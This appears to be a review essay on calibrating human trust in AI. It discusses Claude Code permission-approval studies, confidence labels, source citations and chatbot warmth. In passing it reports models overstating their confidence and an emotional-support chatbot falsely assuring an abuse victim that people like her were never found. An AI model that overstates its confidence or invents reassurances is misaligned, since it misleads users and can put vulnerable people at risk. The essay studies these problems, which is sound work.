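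The same standard applies to AI. A user who checks less is complacent if any of the checks she skips were worth the effort. Otherwise, she is using her time well. The translator who stops looking up terms because she believes the chatbot's error rate is 5% is efficient if it really is 5% and complacent if it is 20%. Her behaviour and state of mind are the same in both cases, so neither she nor an onlooker can tell which she is without an independent measure of the chatbot's accuracy.

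### Six months of growing use

Few studies have followed users over time. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a campus of a German technical university three times over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%, and the average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale.

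These figures are very weak evidence. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 volunteers, who were not all the same people each time, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. There was no comparison group, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. Even if we treat the first and last surveys as separate random samples, the rise of 0.8 points in perceived reliability has a margin of error of about 0.8 either way. The fall from 5.9 to 4.9 in ratings of how safely AI systems handle data might suggest growing caution, but its margin of error is about 1.2.

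Participants' accounts of how they solved difficult problems don't show a steady rise in complacency. The share who went straight from their own thinking to ChatGPT rose from 5% to 26% and then dropped to 9%. The share who thought about the problem, searched the internet and then asked ChatGPT rose from 14% to 39%. This second group had at least seen another source, but they searched before ChatGPT answered, so the search was not a check on its answer. By the last survey, 70% of participants were also using AI to check whether work was correct. If they used the same system to produce the work and to check it, the system could easily repeat its mistakes when checking.

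Participants also solved four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. On the hardest, 48% of answers were right, but participants' belief that their answers were right was 35 percentage points higher. Their confidence that they could prove their answers was about 14 points lower than that belief, so some of them seem to have accepted solutions they didn't think they could verify. Hümmer and colleagues infer that people who work with AI now find it harder to verify solutions than to produce them. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether participants could spot an error in a solution they were given.

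### Approving and interrupting an agent

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, provide better records of what users do. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

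Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to users moving from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something went wrong. If so, they replaced one kind of checking with another that may be better. A programmer who reads the finished code and runs the tests could easily catch more mistakes than one who approves forty separate edits.

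But more interruptions don't necessarily mean more checking. Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Automatic approval also removes the prompts where users could have refused an action, so interrupting becomes the main way to object. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may be giving the agent harder tasks, which need more human input.

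The comparison between new and experienced users also doesn't show how much any one person's habits changed. People who found the agent unreliable may have quit long before their 750th session, and those who remained may have trusted it more from the start.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Efficient users would reduce their checking in this way as a system improved. However, a model judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and both it and the staff may have missed the same mistakes.

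Complex tasks had less human oversight. When other companies' software acted through Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks appeared to have some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Complex tasks may go wrong more often, which would be a reason to supervise them more closely, but they also take more work to check because a long task can involve hundreds of steps.

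### Approval without reading

Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This suggests that step-by-step approval was never much of a check. The figure alone doesn't show that users were careless, because careful users would have approved just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless.

To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced one request on the tester's screen with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

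Anthropic published these results to support replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people did badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than programmers whose own files were at risk. Still, the cockpit studies would lead us to expect this decline over a session when someone with other work keeps seeing harmless requests.

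With *k* at 13.6%, reading a request the way these testers did has less than a seventh of the value of a check that always works. Someone who turns the requests off and reviews the finished work instead may therefore lose very little protection, except against actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its wider sample were irreversible. A person who checked only those would have about one action in 125 to review, which is few enough that she might read each one.

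Users seem to pay attention when a request requires some thought. When Claude Code presented a plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some will have changed their minds about what they wanted, but a rejection rate that high is hard to reconcile with users approving every request without considering it.

Anthropic reported that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands that the agent runs on their computer. Clicking "don't ask again" may have been sensible given how the agent had performed until then. But the choice still applies after the developer replaces the model, and the user no longer sees the requests that might have prompted her to reconsider.

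### Checking in order to learn

Trust doesn't always seem to grow as people use AI more. Programmers, for example, soon see many of the mistakes in the code they use. In Stack Overflow's 2025 Developer Survey, 84% of programmers said they used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who distrusted the accuracy of these tools rose from 31% to 46%, and the share who trusted it fell from 43% to 33%. Different people answered each year, so we can't say that individuals lost trust.

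This lends some support to MacKenzie and Moore's conjecture that people who only act as if they trust may respond faster to bad news than those who trust without thinking. But people can respond only to bad news they receive. The translator might be ready to drop the chatbot as soon as its failure rate exceeded 10%, but if she has stopped checking and notices only a quarter of its errors, she will keep seeing a failure rate of 5%.

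Her mistake was to count only the errors each check would catch. Checks also give her evidence about the answers she doesn't check. Suppose she still believes the error rate is 5%, but looks up every tenth term whether or not it seems wrong. Over 300 terms she makes 30 checks, which take 90 minutes. If she is right about the error rate, they save her 45 minutes of revision, so she loses 45 minutes overall.

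She could decide to go back to checking everything if those 30 checks turn up four or more errors. If the true error rate is 5%, the chance of this is about 6%, so she will seldom return to full checking unnecessarily. If the true rate is 20%, the chance is about 88%. She would then have spent little time discovering a mistake that loses her 3 minutes on every unchecked term, or 15 hours over 300 terms.

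If she looked up only the terms that seem odd, she would catch more errors per minute but learn nothing about the wrong terms that look right. The experienced programmers who step in when something seems to be going wrong also miss errors that look right. They need some checks that don't depend on suspicion, but these are the easiest to give up because they seem pointless on any given day.

The translator may do better to make such checks a routine than to rely on staying doubtful. If she looks up every tenth term as a rule, she can keep doing so after she comes to trust the chatbot, just as Kelsall's regulator keeps inspecting organisations it has full confidence in. She would have to restart her count whenever the model changed.

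## How model behaviour and interface design affect calibration

Looking up every tenth term takes discipline, and the developer could help her by designing the chatbot to mark doubtful answers, link to its sources or ask for her own answer first. A good measure would make her more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but many measures only make people accept fewer answers of both kinds.

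Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right and 20 wrong answers, and users accept 90% of each. The developer adds a warning, and acceptance of both falls to 70%. Users now accept 14 wrong answers instead of 18, so the warning would look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance. But they also accept 56 right answers instead of 72, and they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

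### Making errors visible

Users miss errors that look right, so it would help if the model signalled which answers were doubtful. That requires its stated confidence to vary with its accuracy. Suppose two chatbots each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The first labels every answer "80% sure". The label is perfectly calibrated, but a user with time for 20 checks has to pick answers at random and will catch about four errors. The second labels 80 answers "95% sure" and 20 answers "20% sure", and is right at those rates. The same user can check the 20 doubtful answers and catch 16 errors.

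In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI asked several of the company's models to answer short factual questions and give their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The models were right more often when they gave higher percentages, but they consistently overstated their confidence. Those models are now obsolete, and newer ones may do better. For the translator, though, an overstated percentage can be worse than none. She should look up terms whenever the error rate exceeds 10%, so she won't check a term marked "95% sure", even if such terms are wrong a quarter of the time.

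People also disagree about what confidence labels mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about labels such as "85%". They variously took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or a measure of how closely it followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

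Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most participants also saw an indication of high or low confidence, which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was right or wrong. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked with low confidence 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same small amount, so the confidence marking affected perceived accuracy as much as actual correctness did.

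When the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, trust rose by about 0.5 points if it was right and fell by 1.4 if it was wrong. After that, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Participants only rated a screenshot, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have acted on the answer.

Confidence labels help people judge answers better when they carry real information about accuracy. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the explanations' wording to reflect the probability that the model had computed for its answer, people's estimates moved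 closer to the models' accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

More detailed uncertainty signals aren't necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on individual tokens (words or parts of words), on relations within an answer and on the answer as a whole. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links, search the web less and report relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. People seem to have used the marks on relations instead of checking the answer, although the marks should have prompted them to check.

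A cited source helps in a different way, by making answers quicker to check. The translator stopped looking up terms because she expected a 3-minute check to save her only 1.5 minutes. If the chatbot linked to the right dictionary entry and she could read it in 1 minute, checking would be worthwhile even at the error rate she mistakenly assumed. By checking, she would then discover that the true rate was higher.

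Experiments support this reasoning. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced overreliance across five studies with 731 people only when checking took less effort than solving the task independently. Explanations that don't make checking easier can do harm. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, reported an experiment with 308 people. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers, while they relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot cited sources. *PaperTrail* (2026) adds that sources supported appropriate reliance when the model was right.

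A source is only useful if someone opens it and it supports the answer. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said she probably wouldn't check a source if she were in a rush. Another had followed links to websites that didn't exist, and also thought a link made it seem that the system had done research. In the experiment, participants trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with confidence percentages, although they saw the answers in screenshots and couldn't open the sources.

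### Making trust follow evidence

A developer can also describe a model's weaknesses before people start using it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK. Participants assessed an AI system's predictions about 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction.

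Before the task, some participants saw no example predictions, while others saw confident examples, unconfident ones or one of each. Another group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a great deal. Only this disclosure reliably affected calibration, and only in ratings of individual predictions, where it significantly changed how well trust matched three of six measures of the system's performance. It had no clear effect on trust in the system as a whole once the researchers accounted for how trusting participants had been beforehand.

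Participants' trust in the predictions fell over the 15 cases, but the effect of case order was no longer significant once the analysis included what people had learned beforehand. The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, which isn't surprising because participants never learned the correct diagnoses. Falling trust doesn't by itself show learning, since people may trust a system less after a few correct predictions that looked odd.

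Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the information they received beforehand. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust in the predictions was calibrated. Some of this may reflect differences in the system's accuracy between sets, rather than differences in people's trust. Suppose the system is right about 12 of the 15 cases in one set and 9 in another, and everyone gives it a 75% chance of being right. People who saw the first set are off by 5 percentage points and the rest by 15. The set then explains all of the variation in calibration, even though both groups trust the system equally. In the study, the set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

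With independent test results, users would not have to judge a system from a few cases. A tester who puts 1,000 tax questions to a chatbot and finds 30 errors can estimate its error rate at roughly 2% to 4%. People can use such figures. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, participants followed a model more when they learned that it had been more accurate.

People who are given independent test results may not keep using them. Ventura and colleagues told all participants how accurate the skin-cancer system was overall, but participants' ratings didn't simply match that figure. By their account, earlier experiments suggest that the accuracy people observe often influences them more than the accuracy they are told about. Relying on observed accuracy is sensible for a programmer who sees every failure, but not for the translator, who misses most of the chatbot's errors. Nobody seems to have given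 ordinary chatbot users independent test results and then followed their decisions over several months.

### Keeping users checking

Cognitive forcing measures interrupt people before they can accept an AI's answer automatically. The simplest is to ask for the user's own answer first, because someone who sees the AI's answer first may adopt it without forming a view. If the AI then disagrees with her, she will notice and have a reason to look again. This method requires the user to know something about the subject. For example, a translator who can guess the name of a valve may be able to offer only a useless guess about a tax deduction.

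In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested measures of this type with 199 people. The measures reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefits went mainly to people with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that forcing measures have reduced automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations in tasks with a single decision. But in a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three such measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants reviewed an AI-generated plan and draft for a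 piece of writing. Those prompted about the plan's assumptions were best at judging whether the work contained errors. However, the groups did not differ statistically significantly in how often they doubted error-free work, and most differences in how often they missed errors were not significant either.

An extra step also takes time on every answer, including the right ones. If guessing each term first took the translator a minute, she would spend an extra 100 minutes on 100 terms. She would have to avoid at least four half-hour revisions to save time overall.

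Developers could instead put a search button beside the answer and let the user decide whether to check it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a search button. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit websites. Participants were more likely to search if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Although the button made checking easy, they were no more likely to search when the answer was wrong than when it was right, after accounting for how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot.

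Visiting more websites didn't predict a more accurate answer either, but consulting other AI sources did. This is weak evidence against web searches, because the researchers picked questions with confusing search results and used common misleading results as the wrong options. People also chose which sources to consult, so those who asked another AI system may have differed in other ways.

### Warmth and personalisation

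Developers also influence trust through how a chatbot talks. In the same experiment, half the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one, which began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the subject further. Yazan and colleagues found that warmth roughly doubled the odds of a participant agreeing with a wrong answer, but had no significant effect on checking or on the accuracy of participants' own answers.

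The researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, which is the opposite of the effect of a general warning.

A later experiment found no such effect. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts' assessment. The arguments were the same for everyone, but the assistant's tone was either warm or neutral, and it either did or didn't use analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

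Neither warmth nor personalisation significantly affected trust in the assistant or reliance on it. The researchers measured reliance by participants' final decisions. In every group, more than half of those who had initially approved the budget later rejected it.

The effects on persuasion were different. Participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their confidence fell about 7 points less with an assistant that was only warm, or only personalised, than with a neutral assistant that made no personal references. An assistant that was both warm and personalised was about as persuasive as the neutral one, so the plainest assistant was at least as persuasive as any other. This may not hold for decisions that affect people's own lives. Neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone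 relied on the assistant appropriately.

In one result that looks like as-if reliance, participants who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its arguments. The researchers suggest that these participants may have followed the advice strategically without thinking highly of it, or may have overrated their ability to judge it. They didn't test either explanation.

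Participants in that study spent a median of twelve minutes with an assistant, which may be too short for familiarity to matter. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, January 2026) reports a study of 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. The researchers collected diaries over two weeks, interviewed every participant and read 75 conversations.

Eleven of these users had compared a chatbot's information with its sources or with what they knew from experts, which could support warranted trust. But 17 said that learning to shape its replies had helped them trust it, and one trusted it more "because I've told the AI how to respond to me". Such instructions can make the replies more relevant, but they don't show that the advice is good. Nine had started with other tasks and gradually moved on to discussing their feelings, so some of them may have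 carried over trust from questions with checkable answers to questions that have none.

The chatbots' language may have encouraged such trust. In conversations with 12 of the users, chatbots repeatedly said they were always available. One user had cut off contact with an abusive relative and was afraid of being found. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in this situation and that none of them had been found or harassed. It had no such experience, and the reassurance could have led the user to take fewer precautions.

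Many participants still had doubts. Twelve worried that chatbots told people what they wanted to hear. Another said she neither completely trusted nor distrusted what an AI said, but treated it as one piece of information among others, which is close to what Lange recommends. Volpato and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't measure how good the advice was, so they can't establish that personalisation caused the trust or that users trusted the chatbots too much.

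### What developers say about reliance

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents that describe how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can provide it unless she has said she wants to improve her skills. Claude may also give emotional support, but should show that it cares whether the person has other good sources of support.

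Anthropic also thinks it can be healthy for people to depend on information they can't easily check, as they do with a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to its reliability. This is close to the causal condition that Jacovi and colleagues set for warranted trust.

OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the match between users' trust and a model's reliability through guidance on what the model tells them. OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does. It ranks possible responses from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against language that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

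The ranking alone doesn't determine how sure a model must be to answer without hedging. If the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the model has a probability *p* of being right, a confident answer has an expected score of 4*p* and a hedged one 1 + 2*p*. The model should then answer confidently when *p* exceeds 50%. If a confident wrong answer scores −10 instead, *p* has to exceed about 92%. OpenAI asks for more caution when mistakes would have serious consequences, which amounts to lowering the score for a confident wrong answer.

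These documents state aims and aren't evidence of how the models behave or how users respond. Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI's models overstated their confidence, but they tested much older models. The conversations that Volpato and colleagues collected took place before Anthropic published its constitution and came from several companies' products, so they don't show whether Claude now meets Anthropic's aims.

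Researchers could test Anthropic's aim directly by giving some volunteers a deliberately weakened version of Claude that has the same manner, and seeing whether they accepted fewer answers or checked more than the other volunteers did. Neither company seems to have published such a test.

### Right answers and wrong answers together

*Evaluating interventions for appropriate reliance on large language models* compared three measures in a randomised experiment with 400 participants, who solved logic problems from a law-school admission test and estimated quantities from images. Some participants saw a permanent disclaimer about relying on the model. Others saw uncertain words highlighted or received advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, each measure reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but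 they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately. *PaperTrail* notes that highlighting and indirect answers also often made people take longer.

The experiments by Steyvers and by Kim are more encouraging. When the wording reflected the model's own confidence, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, though the researchers measured only people's estimates of accuracy. Cited sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and, according to *PaperTrail*, supported reliance on right ones. But Warren and colleagues point out that checking the sources didn't eliminate overreliance.

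No trial seems to have shown that such a gain lasts. Participants spent an average of six and a half minutes on the experiment with screenshots and 34 minutes on the one with skin lesions, and neither study tested its participants again later. Warnings and highlights may lose their effect as users get used to them, as the permission requests in Claude Code seem to have done. Links to sources might stay useful for longer because they make checking quicker even when familiar, but they will save the translator time only if she still opens them.
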